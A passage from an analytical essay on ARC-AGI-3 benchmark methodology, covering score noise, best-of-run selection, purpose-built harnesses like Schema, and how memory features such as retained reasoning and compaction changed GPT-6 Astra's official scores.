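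The same calculation applies to ARC Prize's rule that an open-source entry's public and semi-private scores must be within 15 points of each other. If both sets were equally hard and the spread were 35 points on each, an honest entry would break the rule by chance about 8% of the time.

None of this includes errors in the human baseline, which momom2 calls "very noisy". Running a model again doesn't reduce those errors, because every run is scored against the same baseline. Baseline errors matter more for the claim that a system has reached human level than for comparisons between models.

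### How much scores change when the test is repeated

DiG-bench, a set of text games in which the player also has to discover the rules, provides better evidence on repeated runs. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on its 21 public games in each of six conditions. With a basic harness and medium reasoning effort, Astra won 8.7 games on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, which implies that the three runs had 6, 9 and 11 wins. The same model with the same settings therefore won between 29% and 52% of the games.

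The paper's main results use the run with 11 wins, which was better than usual for the basic harness. With Schema, Astra won 19 games in the main run and 19.3 on average, so Schema's advantage at medium effort is larger when averaged over the repeated runs than in the main results.

The paper's headline claim for DiG-bench is slightly luckier than its average result. It says Schema "solves 100%" of the public games at the maximum reasoning setting, but the average over three runs is 20.3 out of 21, and only one run was perfect. The difference is small, and readers know about it only because Zeng and colleagues repeated the test.

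Three runs don't give a precise estimate of the variation, which may differ on ARC-AGI-3. In this experiment, the stronger setups varied less. With Schema, the standard deviation was 0.6 games at every reasoning setting.

### Why did Astra do worse with a little reasoning?

As ARC Prize raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum, its official score with the Standard harness rose, as expected, from 17.5% to 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%. But with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2%, twice its score with low effort.

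The 17.7-point gap is 2.6 times the illustrative standard error of 6.7 points for a difference, so a gap this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. People noticed this pair because it looked odd, and with ten pairs of neighbouring settings across the two harnesses, it is more likely that one would look odd by chance. But Astra played the same games at both settings, so the true standard error is probably smaller than 6.7. The effect is probably real, though a single run at each setting can't prove it.

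The dip at low effort also has a plausible cause. The Standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its visible reply. With reasoning turned off, Astra may do its thinking in the reply, where it can reread it on the next turn, while at low effort it may do some of that thinking privately and then lose it. The run without reasoning cost more than the low-effort run ($49,791 against $38,166), which is consistent with this explanation. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning, low effort scored slightly higher than no reasoning (98.0% against 96.7%), but this evidence is weakened because a dip would be hard to see so close to 100%.

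ARC Prize could check this by rerunning both settings and comparing the length of Astra's replies. The much smaller difference between the top two settings, 59.3% and 62.7%, is well within the noise.

### Keeping the better score

A developer who runs a test several times and reports the best result will usually report a score that is too high, even if every run was honest, because the best run is likely to be a lucky one.

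ARC Prize's headline score of 99.9% for Astra is a mild example. It is the highest of six results with the Provider Adapter harness, which average 98.3%, and it came from the "high" setting, although there are two settings above that. ARC Prize published all six results, so readers don't have to rely on the headline score.

Frieder's 75.56% in the prize competition also comes from the highest-scoring submission, so the same system would probably average somewhat less. The risk of a lucky score is greater on the public games because anyone can play them as often as they like. By April 2026, people had submitted nearly a million scorecards for them.

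Reporting the best result *for each game* inflates a score more than reporting the best complete run. Suppose a model's score on each of 25 games varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points, and we ignore the limit at 100%. Reporting the better of two complete runs adds about 1 point on average, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out within a run. Taking the better of the two scores on every game adds nearly 6 points. Adding more games doesn't reduce this inflation, because the better score is chosen separately for every game.

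The Schema team's first announcement, in July 2026, used a limited form of this. Zeng and colleagues ran every public game with Opus 4.8, reran games that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. This gave 98.98%. Doing the same with GPT-5.6 Sol at two reasoning settings gave 95.35%.

Rerunning only the games where a model scored poorly can raise its average even when the model is no better on the second attempt, because its lucky high scores are kept while its unlucky low ones are replaced. Suppose a model has an even chance of scoring 60 or 100 on a game, so its true average is 80. If it gets a second attempt whenever it scores 60, it ends up with 100 three times out of four, and its average rises to 90.

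Zeng and colleagues stated the rule openly, and in September they published full results for each model without it. Opus 4.8 alone scored 86.1%, Fable 5 alone scored 99.2%, and the two Sol settings scored 91.8% and 96.7%. Applying the July rule to the September results would raise Opus 4.8's score to 96.8%, but most of that increase would come from bringing in a better model. The July figure would be misleading as a score for Opus 4.8, but not as a guide to what the harness could do with the strongest model, since Fable 5 achieved its score without any second attempts.

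Technical failures can create the same bias without anyone choosing the better score. A struggling agent takes longer, so a crash or usage limit is more likely to interrupt it. If researchers replace only the interrupted games, they tend to discard bad results. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* therefore restarts all 25 games whenever one run fails beyond recovery. This happened once, after a computer rebooted, and the restart removed the 1,008-action run on sk48 from the results.

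ARC Prize sometimes can't finish a test at a particular reasoning setting and omits that setting from its results. Unresolved timeouts are more common at higher settings. ARC Prize rightly promises to say when it leaves a result out and why.

### What to publish with a score

The easiest improvement would be to publish the spread of scores across the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize could give the standard deviation, or list the 55 scores in random order without naming the games. Outsiders could then calculate a standard error without learning anything useful about a hidden game. For comparing two models, it would be even better to calculate the difference between their scores on each game and publish the standard error of the average difference.

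Anyone reporting a score should also say how many complete runs they made, how they chose the one they reported, and what happened to runs that failed. This requires no extra runs, and it matters especially for self-reported results on the public games. *Memento 3* (2026), which presents a harness built around Claude Opus 5, reports 100.0% for its own system and 99.0% for the closest rival. Both systems finished every game. A one-point gap could easily disappear in a second run, but each run takes a lot of time and money, as *Memento 3* points out.

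Repeated runs are expensive, and how much they help depends on what is being measured. Suppose the 35-point spread in the earlier example includes 20 points of variation between runs of the same game. Averaging three runs of each game would lower the standard error of a model's score only from 4.7 to 4.2 points, because most of the error comes from which games are in the set. But when comparing two models on these particular games, three runs of each would cut the standard error of the difference from 3.8 to 2.2 points.

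ARC Prize could get a reasonable idea of how much scores vary without repeating every test, by running one strong model and one weak one three times each. It could also rerun a sample of games for each new model, provided it picks them at random and averages the results. It ran Astra at six reasoning settings in each of two harnesses, for 12 runs in all. We would have learned more about the 62.7% score if two of those runs had repeated the maximum setting in the Standard harness instead of testing other settings.

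## Tools and purpose-built harnesses

Luck can move a score by several points, but a change of harness can move it by more than 80. Between them, OpenAI and Zeng and colleagues report scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games under four different harnesses:

| What surrounded the model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The official minimal harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with its memory settings on | 38.3% |
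| Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding harness | 62.3% |
| Schema, a purpose-built harness | 96.7% |

These tests all used the same model, but different teams ran them, so the comparison is rough. Although Codex is a product for programmers and wasn't designed for puzzle games, switching to it from the official harness adds 49 points, which is more than Schema then adds. Perhaps half of the 49 points come from better memory rather than tools, since OpenAI's memory settings add 25 points without any tools.

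### What a purpose-built harness adds

The most common addition is the ability to run code. During a game, a model can write a short program to find every red shape on the grid or the shortest way around a wall, instead of doing this by reasoning alone.

Another is a searchable history, where the harness saves every frame and move in a file that the model searches with code. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a yellow tile disappeared in the last 500 frames, whereas reading all those frames would take about two million tokens. PRO-LONG, a harness by Alexis Fox and colleagues, is built around this idea. It won first place in the 2026 ARC Prize paper competition, according to Faisal.

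Some harnesses also divide the work among *sub-agents*, separate copies of a model that each have their own task and context window. DreamTeam has six fixed roles. Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica, gives exploring, modelling, testing and planning to different sub-agents. Dividing the work keeps each copy's context shorter and lets one copy check another's work, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. DreamTeam's reported score on the public games was 38.1% in May 2026.

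The most successful harnesses have the model write the rules of the game as a program, called an *executable world model* because running it predicts what the game will do next. Schema is a good example.

### How Schema works

In Schema, the model begins by writing a program with two parts. One turns the grid of numbers into objects with positions and other properties, and the other describes what each action does to them. The program has this form:

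> (internal state, current frame, action) → (predicted next frame, new internal state)

The internal state holds facts that aren't visible on the screen, such as how often the player has pressed a switch.

The harness then replays every move made so far through the program and lists the wrong predictions. The program passes only if that list is empty. Suppose the player has made 30 moves and the program predicts 29 of them correctly. The model is given the predicted and actual results of the remaining move and revises a rule, and the harness tests all 30 again. The retest shows immediately whether the revision fixed one case but broke another.

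Next, the model plans inside the program. It chooses a target and a search method, such as trying every one-move plan, then every two-move plan, and so on. The target can be a win or a situation that would show which of two theories about the game is right. None of this planning counts towards the score.

Finally, the harness carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. As long as they match, it continues without consulting the model. If a result differs from the prediction, the harness discards the rest of the plan and reports the difference. In one level of ls20, the program predicted that the symbol the player carries would stay orange, but it turned blue. The model had not yet discovered that one of the objects changes the symbol's colour.

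Zeng and colleagues first announced scores of 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved with the help of reruns. In their later results without reruns, the same model scored 34 to 41 points higher with Schema than with its ordinary coding harness.

None of the four steps refers to a particular game, but they suit worlds with few possible actions, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If other people or chance events were involved, a program would rarely predict everything correctly, and the harness would keep interrupting its own plans.

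### Which parts matter

Zeng and colleagues removed the parts of Schema one at a time to find out what each contributes. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human baselines and allowed 2,000 actions per game.

| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
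| No check of predictions during play | 52.4% |

Every removal lowered the score, but ten games are too few to say much about which part matters most. If the difference between two versions typically varied by 25 points from game to game, its standard error would be about 8 points, so only the last drop would be clearly larger than chance. The agreement among the four results is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four versions were compared with the same complete system, and a lucky run of that system would make all of them look worse.

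The records of individual games are better evidence for the effects. On level 2 of ls20, the player has to refuel at stations that each work only once. The version without the check during play treated them as reusable. It made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after its plan had gone wrong. On level 5 of cn04, where the player fits pieces together, the version with prose notes needed 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the complete system.

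In July 2026, Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET studied the same question in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. Rodionov had built an earlier agent that combined all three and wanted to know which were necessary. The new study compared four versions of a simpler agent, all running on Codex and all able to use Python:

- The first kept a description of the game in words.
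- The second also had to maintain a program of the rules.
- The third was told from time to time to simplify that program.
- The fourth also received tools for checking the program against every recorded frame.

Each version played all 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two reasoning settings each. The fourth version scored highest in all four conditions, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more resources. Requiring a program was less useful when the program wasn't checked. With GPT-5.5, the version that kept notes in words beat the one with an unchecked program at both settings. Using a better model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than changing the version.

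This fits Zeng and colleagues' results quite well. In their experiment, a program that wasn't checked against past moves scored only 3.5 points more than prose notes, well within the noise. An untested program can be wrong in the same ways as a paragraph, and it takes longer to write. Programs seem to have an advantage mostly because a computer can check them automatically and search them for a plan.

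Rodionov then tried two of the versions with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the maximum reasoning setting, the version that kept notes in words finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. In Zeng and colleagues' test, the same model in plain Codex finished only 15 of the 25 games. So a strong model may not need an executable world model, but it still seems to benefit from instructions to keep track of what it has learned. Rodionov notes that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so it may have seen them in training.

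### Why ARC Prize leaves these systems out

ARC Prize reports official scores without any purpose-built harness. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, argues that a score achieved with such a harness partly measures how much intelligence the designers put into it, and that a future AGI should not need "task-specific external handholding" to deal with something new.

The replay program that scores 100% on the public games is an extreme case of the first problem, because all the intelligence in it is human. Most designers are not trying to cheat, and their share of the credit is harder to judge. Symbolica's team said Arcgentica was not specific to ARC-AGI-3. Some programmers who read its published prompts disagreed, because they thought the prompts already contained a lot of information about how the games work.

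ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested them on the full public set. It reports that performance was extremely uneven. For example, the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but didn't help it on bp35. ARC Prize concludes that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

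The example doesn't support that conclusion. Neither tr87 nor bp35 is one of the three games the researchers worked with. If they hadn't seen either, the harness carried over almost perfectly to tr87 and failed on bp35. bp35 is also one of the hardest public games for people, so the model may have been too weak for it. Fable 5 later finished it in Schema.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* raises further doubts. It lists a "Read-Grep-Bash Agent" by Fox and colleagues that scored 50.2% on the public games, dated 13 March 2026, before the benchmark's launch. This is probably the Duke harness, since Fox's group is at Duke University and the description fits. Three of the 25 games can contribute at most 12 points. If the designers had seen only those three at the time, at least 38 of the 50 points came from games new to them. ARC Prize could settle the matter by publishing the results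 for every game and saying which ones the Duke researchers had seen.

The community leaderboard is for systems of this kind. Entries must be reproducible and "general purpose". All its ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported results on the public games, and ARC Prize rightly warns against treating any of them as evidence of progress towards AGI. The list includes ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", presumably a form of the replay program, at 95.3%.

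The table is also a poor guide to which harness is best, because it doesn't list the model each one used. In April, TELL reported 43.9%. By the end of July, Tycho had reported 100.0%, Retrodict 99.9% and Rodionov's earlier agent 99.0%. The harnesses probably improved, but several much stronger models also came out in those months. Tools don't guarantee a high score, either. For its own entry, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and code execution, to play the games, and reported only 5.2% in May.

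### The case for allowing tools

Many skills people learn involve tools. An accountant with a spreadsheet is still doing accounting, and a general intelligence that can program would naturally write a program when a problem calls for one. Zeng and colleagues take this view and conclude that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it.

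ARC Prize answers that its human testers had no such tools. This is a fair point about comparing models with people, though models can already keep written notes in the official test, which the testers couldn't do.

The rule also looks awkward given how AI has developed. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out their reasoning first. A strict ban on outside help would have excluded this technique, because people then applied it from outside the model, but every leading model now reasons this way by itself. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the same history but draws a different lesson. ARC Prize expects the best and most general ideas from harnesses to become part of the models, at which point they will count in the official score.

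That is a reasonable forecast, and Rodionov's results with GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat support it. But it means that the same tool can be forbidden or allowed depending on who runs it. ARC Prize doesn't give models tools in the official test, but it acknowledges in its report that they could be using their own behind the provider's service, where outsiders can't see them. A company might get credit for a code interpreter built into its service, while a university team that added the same interpreter from outside would not.

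Critics of the rule also argue that it is unnecessary. A harness overfitted to the public games should do badly on the hidden ones, so ARC Prize could let everyone enter and score every entry on the hidden games. This would certainly catch the replay program. It would also catch designers who try hundreds of versions of a harness on the same 25 games and keep the best, which is overfitting even if the harness contains no hints about any game.

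But testing a harness on hidden games wouldn't catch everything that worries ARC Prize. Suppose a designer tells the model that a shrinking bar usually shows how many moves are left, and that a pattern in the corner is often the target. This advice would also help with the hidden games, because the same studio made them. The harness would pass the test even though it gives the model knowledge that human players have to work out for themselves.

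### What happened on hidden games

The ARC Prize 2026 competition tested something close to the critics' proposal. Entrants could build any harness, but ARC Prize's rules required them to release their code and barred internet access during the evaluation, which ruled out commercial models such as Claude and GPT. Banwait reports that entrants were also limited to a single graphics card and nine hours of running time. The games were hidden. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists a grand prize of $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

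Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the track with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the grand prize. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the official Standard harness, which is minimal. The two scores come from different sets of hidden games, so the two-point difference is not meaningful. Still, Tufa Labs' system fits on one graphics card and did about as well as one of the strongest commercial models. That is a remarkable result for an open model, and it shows that a system built for this benchmark can do well on games its designers have never seen.

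The harness only partly explains why Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry relied partly on its notes, which listed confirmed rules, ruled-out theories and reusable scripts. But Frieder also had to fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto a single card. He removed parts of the network, stored many of the remaining numbers with only three bits each, and then trained the compressed model to recover some of what it had lost. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. Measuring how much the ARC-specific design contributed would require running the same model in a plain coding harness on the same games.

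(The public leaderboard is called "public" because everyone can see the scores on it while the competition is running. It doesn't use the 25 public games.)

The halfway results in June suggest that a more elaborate harness isn't always better. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs' entry at that stage, The Duck, gave its small model very little guidance. The team found that its handmade tools hurt the model's performance. The third-place entry, forge, could generate several possible moves and have a separate component choose between them, but its best run had these features switched off. Similarly, Rodionov found that the instructions to simplify lowered the score for the weakest combination of model and reasoning setting. A weak model probably has trouble following complicated procedures while also playing the game.

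The competition doesn't show how Schema or Tycho would do on hidden games with the strongest commercial models, because those models couldn't take part. Outside researchers can't test this themselves either. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of learning over long periods, ran into the same obstacle and describes a way around it. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 used ARC Prize's software to write 28 new games designed to differ from the public ones, and the project kept 25. In one check, the model Kimi solved 28% of the levels in each set, so the new and public games seem to be about equally hard for it. The new games have no human baseline because no person has played them, but they could still show whether a harness that finishes every public game also finishes games its designers haven't seen.

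### Does a harness help with anything else?

ARC Prize also says that purpose-built harnesses don't help in new domains. This claim matters more than the one about hidden games, because a harness that works only on ARC-AGI-3 is of little use to anyone else. Zeng and colleagues tested the claim by running GPT-6 Astra on two other benchmarks, with and without Schema.

At medium reasoning effort, Schema had a large lead on DiG-bench and lost only 34 lives, compared with 96 for the basic harness, so it was guessing less. At maximum effort its lead was much smaller, 21 wins to 19, partly because the benchmark has only 21 games.

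MazeBench is a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex. The two runs explored about equally well for the first 10,000 actions, and then Schema pulled ahead. Zeng and colleagues attribute Schema's lead to the program's ability to store knowledge compactly. In one room, the model learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had replaced old text with summaries at least 20 times, the model reached a new ice maze. It added the new room's layout to its program, found a route of 38 moves and followed it without any wrong predictions.

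These results are good evidence that Schema's methods generalise beyond one benchmark. But all three benchmarks are games with hidden rules, so the results don't show that Schema would help with tasks like negotiating a contract or repairing a website. ARC Prize's claim is therefore too strong if it includes Schema, although Schema is still quite specialised compared with a coding harness such as Codex, which people use for all kinds of work.

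### Tools that the model makes for itself

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer. Astra built a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for navigating the maze. It added a second when it learned how fighting worked and a third when it met patrolling guards. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. For more complicated games, Astra wrote small software libraries.

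ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It hasn't published a score for them alongside the official ones.

But the argument about the designers' intelligence is much weaker here. PRO-LONG gave Astra a sandbox and a searchable record of the game, and Astra worked out what to do with them. The designers didn't write a program for dealing with patrolling guards. If we want to know what the model can learn by itself, it seems right to measure its ability to invent the right tool halfway through a game rather than exclude it. The comparison with people is still a problem. Giving the human testers a laptop would hardly help, because most of them probably can't program.

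A sensible compromise would be for ARC Prize to add a test condition that gives every model the same plain sandbox and the same official prompt, with no advice about the games. ARC Prize would run it on the semi-private set and report the results next to the official scores, without claiming that they are a fair comparison with people. Comparing a model's scores with and without the sandbox would show how much it gains from tools it makes for itself. Running Schema on the same games would then show how much its designers' ideas add to that.

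## Memory between turns and the two official scores

ARC Prize's April report, *ARC-AGI-3*, says the official leaderboard "will not use a harness", meaning a purpose-built one. Every model still needs some software around it to play, which ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* calls a "benchmarking harness". This software gives the model no tools or advice, but it controls what the model can remember from one move to the next.

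The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* explains that official scores count "only the language model's own performance". Less than six weeks after Opus 5 set its record, ARC Prize published two official scores for GPT-6 Astra that differed by 37 points, mainly because of memory.

### One turn in the original harness

At the start of each turn, the harness sends the model the fixed prompt, a record of recent turns and the newest frame. The model first reasons in text that the provider usually hides from customers, then writes a reply that names an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the record, but deletes the reasoning.

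Suppose the model spends turn 12 working out that a yellow tile opens a gate only after two presses, and then replies "ACTION3". On turn 13 it can see which control it used and what happened, but not why it chose that control, so it has to work out the rule again. If it had replied "The yellow tile opens the gate after two presses. ACTION3", the rule would still be visible on turn 13.

The original prompt only implied this, stating that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. On 1 June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, did not "think out loud" in their replies and returned only an action. ARC Prize then changed the prompt to invite notes explicitly. To save money, it did not retest the six models it had already scored, presumably the four launch models plus GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

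When the GPT and Gemini models were scored that spring, they could therefore see their recent moves but kept almost nothing of what they had worked out. This can't fully explain the low scores, because Opus 4.6, which ARC Prize did not describe as silent, still scored only 0.5%.

According to OpenAI, the harness discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, a method called *rolling truncation*. If each cell of the grid takes one character, a frame takes about 4,100, so the limit allows roughly 40 turns with one frame each, or only six turns if each has seven frames of animation. The official baselines for the public games average about 680 actions per game, so a model usually saw only a small part of the game. A note from an early turn would disappear unless the model kept copying it into new replies.

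This makes some of the models' failures harder to interpret, because what looks like poor reasoning may be forgetting. In the game dc22, Opus 4.8 finished three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, where it went through five contradictory theories and repeated the same clicks. ARC Prize attributes this to a wrong sub-goal, but a player who can see only the last 40 moves may easily return to a theory it has already disproved. Forgetting may also have contributed to GPT-5.5's trouble committing to a theory in the replays that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines.

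### Retained reasoning and compaction

*Retained reasoning* means keeping the model's private thinking in the conversation instead of deleting it. In the gate example, the model would begin turn 13 with all its reasoning from turn 12 still available, even if its reply had been only "ACTION3".

The harness can carry this reasoning into the next turn without being able to read it. In OpenAI's newer developer interface, the Responses API, the harness can send the ID of the previous response, and the API then includes the earlier reasoning automatically.

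When a conversation grows too long, *compaction* replaces the oldest part with a summary instead of cutting it off. After 300 turns, a few hundred words about the rules found so far, the failed ideas and the current plan might replace more than a million characters of grids. The model should keep its main conclusions, but it loses detail. If the summary leaves out the position of a switch, the model can't look it up, though it could in a purpose-built harness with a searchable history.

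Compaction also frees up space in the context window. Rolling truncation keeps the window nearly full for most of a long game, which OpenAI says can slightly impair a model's performance.

### OpenAI's experiment in July 2026

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. Its researchers looked at some of the model's ARC-AGI-3 attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They then ran the public games in a harness that retained the model's reasoning and used compaction.

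The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with only about a sixth as many output tokens, even though models often score higher when they have more time to think. The model did better with less thinking because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

A rise of 25 points is unlikely to be luck. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 35 points across games, the standard error over 25 games would be 7 points. But OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so we can't tell how much each added. OpenAI also measured its length limit in tokens instead of characters, though it says this makes little difference because the grids take about one token per character.

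The 38.3% should be compared with the 13.3%, since both come from the public games. The official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, which are probably harder. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% makes the improvement from the new settings look fivefold instead of threefold. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, which also suggests that the semi-private games are harder.

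Claude Opus 5's official 30.2% is even less comparable because it comes from the semi-private games and ARC Prize's own harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that there was time to test the model only at high reasoning effort, whereas OpenAI ran Sol at the maximum. The Decoder nevertheless described Sol as "beating" Opus 5, a comparison that OpenAI's own article doesn't make. Finding out which model was better would require running both on the same games, each with its provider's memory features. ARC Prize's results include no such pair of scores.

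### The case for one interface and the case for real-world settings

ARC Prize wanted a single minimal interface so that differences between scores would come from the models and not from the setup around them. It says the interface gives all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. A capable player that knows only its written reply will carry over to the next turn should write down whatever it needs.

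Astra shows that a model can do this well. ARC Prize describes how Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a series of changes to the colour 8 and colour 10 mechanisms. Visible notes also let researchers see what a model has understood, whereas retained reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark should test a model as people use it. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and to summaries of long conversations, and they have the same access in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes the reasoning tests a configuration that OpenAI advises its customers against. OpenAI says it had previously seen low scores on a public benchmark that also turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

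OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but I think it has the better argument, mainly because of how the human testers were treated. ARC Prize aims to test people and AI in the same way, but people could remember their conclusions from one move to the next, while the harness deleted the model's thoughts after each move. If a model fails under these conditions, we can't conclude that it reasons worse than a person with a normal memory, though ARC Prize may be right that an AGI should cope without that memory.

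There was also a narrower dispute about whether the original test was neutral. According to The Decoder, the question was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings. This doesn't quite answer the question, because a standardised request could still affect companies' systems differently.

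Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's point, since his rule bars harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that a provider did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He also said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had discussed at length how best to test the company's models, particularly with compaction.

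The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. That reading seems fair. If the rules allow settings that nearly triple a model's score, a test without them greatly understates what the model can do under those rules.

### Two official scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize adopted both approaches in September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The *Standard harness* is the minimal interface, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the context-management features a provider built for its own model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize said it would report both results from then on and label them clearly.

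These are Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

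The differences are far too large to be due to chance. Both columns use the same model and games, so how the harness handles memory must account for most of the gap.

Effort also matters much more in the Standard harness, where going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points, compared with less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness. Part of the reason is that Provider Adapter scores are already near 100% and have no room to rise. It also makes sense that more thinking on each turn would help a model that keeps losing its reasoning, because it has to redo much of that work, while a model that keeps its reasoning between turns can spread its thinking over the whole game.

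Losing its reasoning seems to have made Astra get stuck as well as take too many moves. ARC Prize counts 167 cases, across the public and semi-private sets, in which Astra solved the same game at the same level of effort in both harnesses. With 80 games and six levels of effort, there should be 480 possible cases. Astra must have solved nearly all of them in the Provider Adapter harness to score as it did, at least on the semi-private games. If so, it failed to finish well over half of its games in the Standard harness.

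In those 167 cases, the Provider Adapter runs took a little over a quarter of the time and used 49% fewer tokens in total. The saving may have been larger on the other games, since these 167 were the ones Astra could finish even with a poor memory.

### Which kind of memory made the difference?

With reasoning effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter harness still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% (first row of the table). Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to keep at that setting. This suggests that keeping private reasoning, the most natural explanation of the gap, doesn't fully explain it.

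Compaction may explain that increase, because the model would keep a summary of the whole game instead of losing its early turns. The provider's system might also allow a longer conversation before shortening it, or "none" might not switch off every kind of hidden state. ARC Prize changed several things at once, as OpenAI had in July, so its results don't show which of these mattered.

ARC Prize could separate the effects of the two features by running Astra at one level of effort in four conditions: with neither feature, with retained reasoning only, with compaction only, and with both. If compaction explained most of the difference in score, ARC Prize could write its own summarising procedure and offer it to every model. It can't do this for retained reasoning in closed models, because the provider controls that text.

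The gap also doesn't show that memory alone is enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3% on the public games. Astra used its memory much more effectively.

### How the press compared the scores

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, reports that press coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the minimal Standard harness, so the comparison mixed an improvement in the model with a change in its memory. Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in eight weeks.

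Constantin's headline goes too far in the other direction by crediting the score to the harness and "not the model". The article is right that the harness mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in one harness than with maximum reasoning in the other. But Sol's July result with the same kind of memory is good evidence that the model also mattered a great deal.

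Other writers were more careful. Buntz (2026), writing for *R&D World*, put the lower score first in the headline and mentioned the adapter. The programmer Simon Willison gave both scores but, like Constantin, wrongly called the Provider Adapter harness OpenAI's. ARC Prize ran both tests with its own software. OpenAI supplied the memory features used in the second harness, the same ones it sells to its customers.

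### Official scores from March to November 2026

The next table lists the models that set records in 2026 and others with a score in each harness. ARC Prize had only one official condition before September, so earlier scores are in the Standard column.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
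| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The later scores in the Standard column come from ARC Prize's December results, as Faisal reports them. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave 79% for Fable 5.2 in November, which differs from the score in the column by two points. The two figures may come from different runs or levels of effort, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that small.

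Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without identifying the harness used. I put it in the Provider Adapter column because it is far above the model's Standard score and because *Results* lists the higher score for the other three models that have two.

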